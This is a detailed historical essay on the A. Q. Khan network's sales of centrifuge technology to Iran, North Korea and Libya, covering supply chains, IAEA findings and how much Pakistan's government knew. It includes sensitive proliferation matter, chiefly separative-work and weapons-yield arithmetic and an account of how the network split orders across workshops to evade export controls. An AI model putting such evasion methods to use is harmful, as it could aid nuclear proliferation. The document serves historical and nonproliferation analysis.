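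The offer itself survives as one handwritten page, which Iran showed to inspectors in January 2005. It had no date, name, signature or address, as Goldschmidt (2005), then the IAEA's head of safeguards, told the agency's board. Most accounts put the meeting in Dubai, but by late 2007 the agency still did not know who had written the page. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists what was on it:

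- a dismantled sample centrifuge, with drawings and specifications for making more
- drawings and calculations for a complete plant
- materials for 2,000 machines
- vacuum and electrical equipment, and a full set of workshop tools
- equipment for turning uranium gas back into metal and casting it

Casting uranium metal is a step towards a bomb core and has little to do with fuel for the power reactor Iran was trying to finish at Bushehr.

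Iran says it took only the drawings and some parts of one or two dismantled centrifuges, and bought ordinary items on the list directly from other companies. It says it did not pursue the casting equipment. But it had a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, which it said the sellers had included without being asked. By November 2007 the agency had seen no sign that Iran had used the document.

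The IAEA concluded that year that Iran's account of the 1987 purchase was consistent with everything else it had learned from documents and network members. Laufer reports a belief that the deal was far bigger and included help with a plant of 50,000 P-1s. The handwritten page mentions nothing on that scale, but Iran began building a plant of roughly that size in 2001, so someone may have confused the later plan with the earlier deal. The price is also uncertain. Pollack says Iran paid a few million dollars, which Khan split with Gotthard Lerch and other partners. Khan wrote in 2003 that he "must have got money for it ($1 million)".

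### Parts first ordered by Libya

For six years Iran did little with its purchase. By its own account, only three researchers worked on centrifuges until 1993, and they never asked the sellers for help.

Iran says the network then approached an Iranian company with a new offer. Some of the network's members gave a different account, and the IAEA could not establish who had approached whom first. Under the deal, Iran received parts for 500 P-1 machines and a second set of P-1 drawings, apparently identical to the first. A former Iranian official said there were two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996.

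Tahir told the Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said he moved them through Dubai on an Iranian company's merchant ship, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, in Emirati dirhams. The money arrived in two briefcases and went into the apartment Khan used on his visits to Dubai.

The parts came from machines that Pakistan had retired. Dawn reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright, found that members of the network had secretly removed them. The IAEA concluded that most of the goods were originally meant for Libya. According to Pollack, Libya had made a deal with Khan in 1991, but UN sanctions the next year made delivery too difficult. If so, Khan had goods and no buyer by 1993, which partly supports Iran's claim that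 the sellers approached it.

The Iranians were unhappy with what they received. They held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and said that those from 1996 on dealt with the poor quality of the parts and with technical questions. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the sellers tried to make amends by giving Iran a full set of general drawings for the P-2, as key members of the network confirmed to the IAEA. In 1997 the sellers also replaced a batch of bad bellows. The P-2 was much the better machine, but Khan could use its drawings to placate a customer because a copy cost him almost nothing.

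It is less clear whether Iran also received P-2 parts. Laufer reports a suspicion that it did, and says that the $3 million paid for them. But the police statement mentions only used centrifuge units, and the IAEA said in 2007 that it had no credible procurement information showing that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or components in those years. Iran maintains that it did no work on the P-2 drawings until 2002. The agency doubted this in 2004, because the contractor who took up the design in 2002 had modified it remarkably fast. In 2007 it accepted that Iran's account of its declared P-2 work was consistent with the evidence.

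### Twenty years to a working plant

Iran had drawings of Pakistan's centrifuge, but it took about 12 years to put uranium gas into a machine, compared with 28 months for Pakistan. It did so in 1999 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a Tehran workshop belonging to Iran's atomic energy organisation, and by 2002 it had tested up to 19 machines with uranium. In 2001 it started building at Natanz, in central Iran, where it planned a pilot plant of about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant of more than 50,000. On 3 November 2007 inspectors confirmed that the main plant had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each, 2,952 in all, and that Iran had fed gas into all of them.

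The bad parts explain some of the delay. Iran told the IAEA that between 1993 and 1999 it still had trouble making components and producing centrifuges that ran reliably. The agency believed this, partly because Iranian engineers had asked the network the kind of questions that people with failing machines would ask. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. For example, a rotor that is slightly out of balance can destroy itself at working speed, and technicians learn to balance one mostly by practice. Iran lacked Khan's years at FDO and his experienced suppliers. It had only drawings, worn-out samples and a middleman who would meet its engineers once or twice a year.

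At least two of the 20 years between Iran's first purchase and its first industrial cascades, and probably more, were not due to technical difficulty. Iran says it put few people on the project until 1997. It suspended enrichment in late 2003 under diplomatic pressure, after inspectors learned about Natanz, and the suspension still held in November 2005.

The plant was not working well even in 2007. It had taken in about 1,240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride since February, less than the IAEA expected for a plant of its design. Iran said it had enriched uranium to 4.8 percent U-235, but the highest level the agency had measured in its samples was 4.0 percent.

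By then, though, Iran was making the machines itself. It told the agency which workshops made the parts, and most of these workshops belonged to military industries. It still got vacuum equipment and special metals from abroad. The uranium traces fit this shift from imports to home production. The IAEA reported in 2004 that imported components carried particles of both low and highly enriched uranium, while those made in Iran carried mostly low enriched uranium. Iran attributed the particles to contamination on the parts it had bought. The agency thought this explained much of what it had found, but it had not ruled out other sources.

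### From the P-1 to Iran's own models

Iran's IR-1 is its version of the P-1, Pakistan's copy of a Dutch design. The machine Iran developed from the P-2 drawings was less like the original. In 2002 Iran's atomic energy organisation hired the owner of a private company in Tehran to develop it. He decided that Iran could not make the P-2's steel rotor, and designed a simpler one in carbon composite. He built seven machines and tested them without uranium. He found most of what he needed inside Iran, but not the magnets, bearings and oils. He bought 150 magnets abroad and then tried to order tens of thousands, but the suppliers cancelled. The organisation ended his contract in March 2003.

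In November 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was mechanically testing a "new generation" of centrifuge. Its later models include the IR-2m and IR-4, which use carbon fibre in place of the P-2's steel rotor, and the more powerful IR-6. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* points out that more powerful machines allow a secret plant to be smaller and easier to hide. The change of material also made Khan's old list of suppliers less useful to governments trying to stop the programme, because Iran now needed somewhat different goods.

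### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days. They destroyed or badly damaged all of its known enrichment plants except one that inspectors had never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets. The agency told its member states in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

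A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes again hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran has told the IAEA that it will not discuss the return of inspectors while the American president threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

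Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but they have not been to any of the bombed sites. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told his board in November 2025 that inspectors had already returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA (2025)), so the Associated Press seems to be wrong in calling Bushehr the only facility they have inspected since June 2025.

The main worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the agency has been unable to verify since the first strikes. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. By the separative-work formula, enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A small surviving plant could do the rest, so it matters that nobody outside Iran can say what is at Isfahan.

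### North Korea

Khan's laboratory had official business in North Korea. Pakistan began working with the country on missiles in 1992, and the laboratory developed the Ghauri, an adaptation of North Korea's No Dong missile. Laufer counts at least 13 visits by Khan before 2004. The visits and the missile work are well established. Pakistani governments have said the visits concerned conventional weapons, and North Korea denies ever buying enrichment technology.

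The usual account is that Pakistan paid for the missiles partly in centrifuges. Its foreign currency reserves ran low in 1996, and a swap would have saved dollars. Khan has supported this account, though not consistently. In a letter written for his wife in December 2003 and quoted by Pollack, he described a bribe, claiming that a top general had accepted $3 million from North Korea through him and had then told him to supply "some drawings and machines". Later he described an arrangement between states, saying he had sent the centrifuges as part payment for the missiles. Khan has also claimed that Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, knew of the exchange, which Karamat denies.

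In his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), Musharraf wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges and had arranged coaching that included visits to Pakistan's plants. Musharraf wanted readers to believe that Khan had acted without the state, so his account is not reliable on that point. The number of centrifuges is more believable, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what had left the country under him and his predecessors. If the number is right, North Korea received some coaching and working examples of the P-2, the better machine, while Iran apparently got only drawings of it.

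Pollack also mentions that Khan reportedly told a Pakistani general about an earlier sale to North Korea, in the 1980s, and said the North Koreans could not use what they had bought. No other evidence for this has emerged.

In April 2003 German authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal that was carrying a large cargo of aluminium tubing to North Korea. The tubes' specifications suggested that they were for the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges. A country that orders casings in bulk has probably gone well beyond studying samples, though the tubing does not prove that a plant exists. American officials thought that North Korea might be close to finishing a plant with thousands of machines. Other governments and independent experts were still debating this when Albright and Hinderstein reviewed the evidence in 2006. North Korea denied having any centrifuge programme.

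North Korea settled the question in November 2010 by showing a centrifuge hall at its Yongbyon nuclear complex to a group of Americans, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The machines resembled the P-2, according to Pollack. Hecker's hosts said the plant had 2,000 of them in six cascades and could do 8,000 separative work units a year. That would be four units per machine, too many for a P-1 but about right for a P-2. The figures seem plausible, though the visitors could not check them.

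The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material, including photographs from state media. In September 2026 it reported a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, and said that an enlarged annex at a second site, Kangson, had started operating (Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026)). If the new cascades are the size of those Hecker heard about, the building could hold more than 9,000 machines. North Korea also finished the exterior of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant by late October, about six weeks after starting work on it, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

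### Offers to Iraq and others

The best evidence of an offer that led to no sale comes from Iraq. In 1995 UN inspectors found documents at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, including an Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to the memo, a middleman who said he represented Khan had offered a bomb design, help with enrichment, and materials from Western Europe, which would come through a company Khan owned in Dubai. Pollack gives the terms as an "A.B.", presumably an atomic bomb, in about three years for $150 million. The intelligence officers thought the motive was money.

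The documents are less definite about Iraq's refusal than Wood and colleagues are. Scientists in the weapons programme did suspect a sting, but they advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample of the goods anyway. They later told inspectors that no sample ever came, and the Gulf War began three months after the offer. Pakistan and Khan denied making the offer, and investigators in the 1990s could not establish whether the memo was authentic.

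There is less evidence for the other cases. Associates of Lerch approached South Africa in the late 1980s, but it already had its own centrifuge programme. Khan reportedly visited Syria several times in the 1990s. Its president, Bashar al-Assad, denied any meetings but said he had rejected a written offer from Khan in early 2001. Reports of an offer to Egypt are even vaguer.

The network may also have had a buyer whom nobody has identified. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation of the network, told Pollack that its members used to talk about "the fourth customer", and that there were records of shipments that investigators never found. Inspectors followed one lead to a large building in north-eastern Syria, which turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory. Pollack's own candidate is India, the country Khan had wanted the bomb to deter. He notes that it is the only other state known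 to run centrifuges similar to Pakistan's. That similarity is fairly weak evidence, though, and the missing shipments could have other explanations.

### How much Pakistan's government knew

Pakistan's official position is that Khan acted alone and for his own gain. Khan said so on television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Musharraf explained that the nuclear scientists had needed complete autonomy to maintain secrecy. He has also argued that what left the country was mostly knowledge, which guards cannot detect. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research institute, counters that investigators have traced large amounts of hardware going in and out of Pakistan over many years.

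Khan's own statements don't help much on this question. In his letter of December 2003, he blamed the generals, who "first used us". Eight weeks later he took all the blame on television. After Musharraf's power weakened, Khan said that a military agency had written the confession for him. According to Pollack, Khan has also claimed at various times that the military alone was responsible, and that foreigners did it all.

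General Mirza Aslam Beg commanded Pakistan's army from 1988 to 1991. Henry Rowen, a senior Pentagon official, said Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share its nuclear technology with Iran if American support proved inadequate. Robert Oakley, the American ambassador, remembered Beg describing an understanding under which Iran would get nuclear help in return for oil and conventional weapons. Beg called Rowen's story a lie. But he later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, and said Khan had assured him they were too outdated to be of much use to Iran in the short run. Benazir Bhutto, the prime minister for part of that time, said her policy was to export no nuclear technology and that the military must have known what was happening. Beg had refused to let her into Khan's laboratory. Khan has said that two people close to Bhutto pressed him to sell.

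The dates complicate any case against Beg. Iran made its first purchase before he took command, and the big shipments of the mid-1990s came after he left. Pakistan's government has said that P-1 parts went to Iran between 1989 and 1991, which would fit his admission, but the IAEA's chronology lists no deliveries in those years. His remarks are decent evidence that the head of the army was willing to tolerate such sales, but not that he ordered any.

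The case for state involvement is stronger with North Korea. The missiles were for Pakistan's armed forces, so the state had something to gain. Military officers travelled with Khan, and programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from the normal export controls. Albright and Hinderstein report that analysts think the government is most likely to have known about or approved the dealings with North Korea, out of those with the three main customers.

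Libya's order, by contrast, suggests that Khan was acting without the army's approval. Libya wanted an entire plant, and Khan had the parts for it made abroad. Albright told Pollack that producing 10,000 centrifuges in Khan's own laboratory "would have been noticed". Khan would have had less reason to worry about that if the army had approved the order.

Pakistani officials at least had plenty of warning. Khan could use cargo planes, and customs did not inspect his goods. He also owned far more property than his salary could explain. Scientists at his laboratory reportedly warned the authorities about suspicious activities in 1998. In 1999 the government published an advertisement explaining how to apply to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, the laboratory's staff handed out brochures for nuclear technology and assured visitors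 that the government had approved everything on offer. Pakistani intelligence later said the brochures were fakes, a claim Breivik and Toft find unconvincing. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001 but did not charge him.

Most specialists think Khan had at least the tacit consent of some powerful people. Paul Leventhal, founding president of the Nuclear Control Institute, said it "borders on the incredible" that the military leadership did not know (Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005)). But no one has produced a written order, and Pakistan has never let foreign investigators question Khan in person. The evidence fits a state that wanted the deal with North Korea, had some officers who were unconcerned about his dealings with Iran, and did not look closely at the rest.

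### When the supplier no longer mattered

Governments broke up Khan's network in 2003 and 2004. Iran started its first industrial cascades about three years later, and North Korea showed Hecker a finished plant in 2010. Both countries were already making or assembling their own machines when the arrests began, so the arrests cut off a source of advice and spare parts but did not end either programme.

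A sample and a set of drawings clearly saved both countries work. In 2003 the IAEA's enrichment experts told Iran that it could not, as it claimed, have reached the level they saw at Natanz from open literature and computer models. It is harder to say how much time the drawings saved. Iraq, with help from several German engineers, was testing a centrifuge within four years of starting, while Iran needed three times as long with drawings and bad parts. Scott Kemp, one of Wood's co-authors, goes further and argues that many states could build a simple centrifuge without foreign help.

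Export controls could still hinder a country at a late stage, when it needed something in bulk that it could not yet make, as with the cancelled magnet orders and the tubing stopped in the Suez Canal. But Iran was most vulnerable between 1993 and 1999, when its machines did not run reliably and its engineers depended on Khan's people for replacement parts and answers. American intelligence agencies suspected in the early 1990s that Pakistan had given Iran drawings and machine tools. According to Albright, whom Breivik and Toft cite, the agencies did not have enough proof to win political support for acting.

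## Libya: an enrichment plant ordered from abroad

Iran and North Korea could build their own centrifuges from samples and drawings, but Libya doubted that it could. Khan first offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984. The senior official he met declined because he thought Libya lacked the trained people and industry, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Libya got only P-1 drawings and some parts from the 1991 deal, which UN sanctions cut short, and felt it had overpaid.

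Libya returned to the network in 1995, and by the end of 2000 it was ordering a complete plant. Albright and Hinderstein point out that normally only governments and large companies in industrial countries take on such a project. The order got around the objection of 1984, since foreigners would supply the industry Libya lacked.

### What Libya ordered and what arrived

Khan and Tahir met the Libyans in Istanbul in 1997, and later in Casablanca and several times in Dubai. The IAEA reconstructed the deliveries from Libyan statements, shipping papers, interviews with network members and the equipment.

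| Item | Ordered or discussed | Delivered by December 2003 | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | Machines for a pilot plant | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more, from 1997 | Tested single machines and began three small cascades |
| P-2 samples | Two | Two, in September 2000 | Ordered the full plant |
| P-2 centrifuges | 5,000, later raised to 10,000 | Large quantities of parts from December 2002, but no rotating parts | Left them in their boxes |
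| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes, in 2000 and 2001 | Stored it |
| Machine shop | Tools for making centrifuge parts | Late 2001 | Left it in its boxes |
| Bomb documents | Not known | Late 2001 or early 2002 | Nothing, by its own account |

Dawn, citing findings from Albright's institute, reported that one of the two sample P-2 machines lacked the coating that protects the metal from uranium hexafluoride. Without that coating, the machine could not have enriched uranium.

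The uranium came in two small cylinders and a large one. Laufer gives the total as 1.87 tons, slightly below the IAEA's figure. One of the small cylinders held depleted uranium, which has less U-235 than natural uranium and is of little use except for tests. The agency traced the cylinders' route but could not confirm where the uranium came from. Tahir said Khan had told him of a shipment by air from Pakistan, while Laufer mentions inconclusive evidence pointing to North Korea.

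The bomb documents described a Chinese warhead. They included notes in English from lectures by named Chinese experts, and Albright and Hinderstein infer that the note-takers worked for Khan because they made fun of his rival Munir Ahmad Khan. The warhead was too big for Libya's Scud missiles, though an aircraft could have dropped it. Libya said it had never checked whether the documents were credible. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) called this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. But inspectors found no sign of weapons work in later visits to Libyan institutes and factories, and by 2008 the agency had no evidence against Libya's account.

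Khan reportedly received more than $100 million from Libya, according to Laufer. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report does not give the total.

### Eight to ten bombs a year, on paper

The output of the plant depends mainly on how much separative work a P-2 does. The figures that Hecker's North Korean hosts gave for similar machines imply 4 SWU a year each. A common rule of thumb allows 5,000 SWU for one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium. For Libya's order, then:

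- 10,000 machines × 4 SWU = 40,000 SWU a year
- 40,000 ÷ 5,000 = 8 weapons a year

Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have made enough enriched uranium for roughly 10 weapons a year, which implies about 5 SWU per machine. The rule of thumb is fairly cautious, because with natural uranium as feed and 0.3 percent U-235 left in the waste, 5,000 SWU produces about 26 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, more than the 15 to 20 kilograms Albright estimates for a crude weapon. Even at 4 SWU per machine, the plant would have had several times the capacity that Western agencies thought Pakistan had before 1992.

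Libya's 220 P-1 machines were useful mainly for practice. By Albright and Hinderstein's estimate, 500 of them could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium in a year, so 220, all working perfectly, would have needed about nine years to make enough for one bomb.

### Aluminium parts from Malaysia

A P-2 has about 100 different components, so the order came to roughly a million parts, far too many to make discreetly in Khan's old laboratory. The network had each workshop make a few types of part and sent nearly everything to Dubai for repacking.

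Tahir organised this. His family's company in Dubai, SMB Group, dealt in computers, and he got to know Khan in the 1980s while selling air-conditioning equipment to the laboratory. Breivik and Toft write that Khan apparently treated him like a son and paid for his wedding, the only occasion that brought most of the network together. Tahir's wife was Malaysian, which gave him the right to live in Malaysia.

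The best-documented supply line ran through Malaysia. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes it, relying on Tahir's statements, company records and interviews with factory staff. In 2001 Tahir planned to make aluminium parts in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, an engineer there, but instead he took a business plan to Scomi Group, a Malaysian oil-services company. The plan was to make parts for the oil and gas industry, with a customer in Dubai. Scomi set up a subsidiary, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), with a small factory at Shah Alam and about 30 permanent staff.

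In April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss citizen, as a technical consultant. His father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Urs installed British and French machine tools, some bought through his father and some through his brother Marco's company. On his advice, SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, in grades that were not on any control list, from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar, a German metal company.

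SCOPE's machinists then cut the metal from the drawings Tinner gave them. When they finished a part, he took back its drawing and deleted the copies on the factory's computers. He said he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

SCOPE sent the parts in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all to Aryash Trading in Dubai. The police also found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to another Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but that consignment went to a third company instead, on Tinner's instructions. Libya did not appear in SCOPE's records. Tahir arranged the last stage from Dubai, and the authorities seized one of his cargoes from the ship *BBC China* in October 2003.

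Malaysian police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. Many accounts, including Laufer's chronology, give $13 million instead. They also put the contract at 25,000 parts, but the SCOPE parts that the police list from the *BBC China* cargo alone add up to about 25,400.

The whole contract was probably several times larger. SCOPE made 14 types of part, so one of each for 10,000 machines would be 140,000 parts. That is 14 percent of the million parts Libya needed, close to Albright and Hinderstein's figure of 15 percent for SCOPE's share. It is unclear how many of these parts SCOPE had made by the time the work stopped.

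### Workshops in other countries

The IAEA lists 13 countries whose companies made or shipped goods for the plant: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Turkish workshops supplied the electrical equipment. They imported components from Europe and elsewhere, assembled them into motors and power supplies, and sent these to Dubai under false end-user certificates, in which a buyer declares who will use the goods. Tahir named two Turkish suppliers, the engineers Jireh and Selim Alguadis. He said that Friedrich Tinner, in Switzerland, prepared safety valves and other parts and had European companies make many of the materials, but kept no stock himself.

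A South African company, Tradefin Engineering, built the large system to feed uranium hexafluoride into the cascades and draw off the product and waste. Libyan engineers told the IAEA that they had studied a complete set of supporting equipment during a training visit to another African country, presumably South Africa. The equipment was never shipped to Libya.

Tradefin also tried to make the P-2's steel rotors but failed. Dawn's account of the institute's findings suggests that the network had trouble finding anyone who could make them.

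Libya's machine shop, known as Project 1001, was originally meant to make replacements and extra centrifuges once the first 10,000 were in place. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya might also have used it to make any part the network could not deliver. The shop's tools came mostly from Spain and Italy. Tahir alleged that Peter Griffin drew up the plans, supplied a lathe and a furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for courses. British and Emirati investigations of Griffin ended without a prosecution.

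### What the suppliers knew

Some suppliers knew they were helping to build an enrichment plant. Tahir admitted to arranging shipments, and Johan Meyer of Tradefin told South African prosecutors that he knew what his equipment was for. The Malaysian police believed that the suppliers who knew were mostly Europeans who had done business with Khan since the 1980s. But for several of the people the police named, the main evidence in their account is Tahir's word, and he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

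At the other extreme were companies that the network deceived. Bikar, for example, sold ordinary aluminium to what looked like a normal factory. Breivik and Toft list four German-owned and South Korean companies that supplied metal or equipment, and think only one of them, De Young Engineering, probably had any idea what it was involved in.

Other companies failed to ask questions when they had reason to, or broke export rules without necessarily knowing that the goods were going to Libya. Four executives of the Japanese company Mitutoyo pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia. Inspectors reportedly found Mitutoyo machines in Libya. The executives evidently knew they were evading Japan's export controls, but their pleas do not show that they knew who the final customer was.

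SCOPE's role is the hardest to judge. The company said it had made the parts from a drawing it received, for oil and gas work (The Star, *Scope parts were ordered for oil and gas work*, 2004). A spokeswoman argued that the order had given no cause for suspicion because oil and gas machinery needs thousands of aluminium and steel components (Energy News Bulletin, *Scomi sullied Libyan nuclear scandal*). The company also told the Taipei Times (2004) that its engineers lacked the expertise to know what the parts were for, and that up to 30 other Malaysian companies could have made them.

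Good evidence supports the claim about the engineers. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute, and specialists at both had difficulty confirming that the parts came from a centrifuge. The board said the parts could fit many industrial or household machines, and that nobody could identify their use without seeing much more of the assembly. If nuclear specialists had trouble identifying the parts, the machinists at Shah Alam had little chance of doing so. A chip foundry can be in a similar position when a customer hides the real buyer.

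SCOPE's managers had reasons for suspicion beyond the parts themselves. A consultant collected every drawing and wiped the computers, and the customer who had brought him in placed a single large order. American officials reportedly doubted that the company was as innocent as the police said. Breivik and Toft note that the owner of SCOPE's parent company was the son of Malaysia's prime minister. This may have given the police a reason to be lenient, but it is not evidence of what the managers knew. The public evidence suggests that the managers more likely failed to ask questions than knowingly took part.

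They also had no legal duty to ask. The police said Malaysian law did not control the parts, so nobody at SCOPE had to explain the order to a licensing officer. A Dutch or German company making the same parts would at least have had to consider a catch-all control.

Splitting up the work kept the suppliers ignorant of its purpose, but this worked much better for some parts than for others. A workshop can make a casing or a flange without knowing what it belongs to. A steel rotor is much harder to make this way, because few other products have such demanding specifications, so the maker could guess what it is for. The maker also probably needs help from someone who has made one before. This may be why the network delivered so many of the stationary parts and none of the rotating ones.

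### Why Libya had no plant in 2003

Libya could not use its P-2 parts for enrichment because it lacked the rotors. This only partly explains the failure, because Libya also made little progress with the equipment it did have.

Libya made the most progress with the P-1 centrifuge. A European expert had worked there until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge, but by October 2000 Libyan technicians had successfully tested one of Khan's. They then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. Wood and colleagues estimated that weapons-grade uranium requires at least 30 to 40 stages, so the two smaller cascades could only have been for training. None of the three was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved everything to another site for security reasons. Libya says it never put uranium into any of the machines. Some of the equipment carried traces of enriched uranium, but after analysing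 components from Pakistan, the IAEA accepted that the traces were already on the equipment when it arrived from abroad.

Libyan staff had little preparation for running a plant. Foreign experts trained them in welding, power systems, gas handling, quality control and computer-controlled machining. According to Libya, nobody gave them practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. They had two compact discs with full sets of P-1 and P-2 drawings and manuals for assembly and testing. Iran's engineers, who had better facilities and more time, had found manuals a poor substitute for hands-on experience.

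Libya also had very little uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. A plant of 50,000 SWU a year, making weapons-grade material from natural uranium, would have used more than 80 tonnes of the gas annually. Libya's 2 tonnes would have lasted less than nine days and produced about 6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not enough for a bomb. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, enough to supply the plant for more than 25 years, but it could not turn this into gas. A conversion facility that it bought from a Japanese company in the 1980s came without assembly instructions, and the part for making uranium hexafluoride never arrived. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked for equipment to make 15 to 30 tonnes a year, which would have covered little more than a third of the plant's needs at best, but they did not get it.

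Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who interviewed Libyan officials for a book on the programme, traces these problems to the Libyan state. Muammar Gaddafi dismantled most of the country's institutions in the 1970s to concentrate power in his own hands, which left few people able to plan a complicated project or check its progress. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, reports that even the programme's telephones and photocopiers did not work. Staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the country's research reactor.

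Libya had too few scientists to dismiss the ones who stayed away from work. *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) reports that some found the commute too long and others had taken second jobs because the pay was so poor. Libya hired foreigners to fill the gaps, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike when Egypt and Libya fought in 1977.

Some of these examples are from the 1970s and 1980s, so they are weaker evidence about 2003. The crates are ambiguous too, because there was little reason to unpack P-2 parts before the rotors came, and those parts had been arriving for only a year when Libya gave up the programme. The machine shop was still in its boxes after two years in the country, although technicians had been to Spain to learn how to use it and it was Libya's only chance of making the parts that the network could not supply.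 This is harder to excuse, and it supports Braut-Hegghammer's view that the weakness lay in Libya as well as in its suppliers.

Sources disagree about how close Libya came. Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that it could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if the network had stayed in business, since the sellers had also promised technical help. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq, the head of the nuclear programme, told Braut-Hegghammer that they had been five years from a nuclear weapon. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she calls their estimate clearly unrealistic. Both men had reason to exaggerate what Libya had given up, because they felt that the United States and Britain had given too little in return. Albright and Hinderstein's forecast deserves more weight, but it assumes that someone would have solved the rotor problem. Iran, whose engineers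 were more capable, took about 12 years from its first purchase to put gas into a single machine.

The plant seemed cheap. If $100 million was roughly the full price, Libya was paying about $10,000 per centrifuge, including the piping, power supplies and machine shop. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* concludes that the black market was not enough to build and sustain a nuclear programme. That is right for Libya, whose money bought a few P-1 centrifuges that ran and a warehouse of parts for a better model, but no enriched uranium. Iran paid the network far less, but it learned to make its own centrifuges and ended up with a working plant.

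## How the network was exposed, and what followed

In the late 1990s the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, set out to learn who Khan's businessmen were and what they were shipping. Their evidence about Iran had been too weak to act on. They gathered much better evidence about Libya, but any step against the network would show Khan that they were watching.

### Inside the network

In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, noted evidence linking Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. In September it reported that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades. Libya received its two sample P-2 centrifuges that month and later ordered thousands more, so the British seem to have heard about the big order very early. By March 2002 they knew that Khan was running the business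 through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia, where the SCOPE factory began its main shipments only that December.

American agencies also knew by 2000 that centrifuge equipment was on its way to Libya, according to the *Case Study* of Libya (2005) by a presidential commission on American intelligence. The commission considered this work a success and found that analysts knew quite accurately what Libya had bought, but it noted that they tended to assume a country could use whatever it could buy. In 2001 the analysts moved the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007, a date that inspections later showed to be unrealistic.

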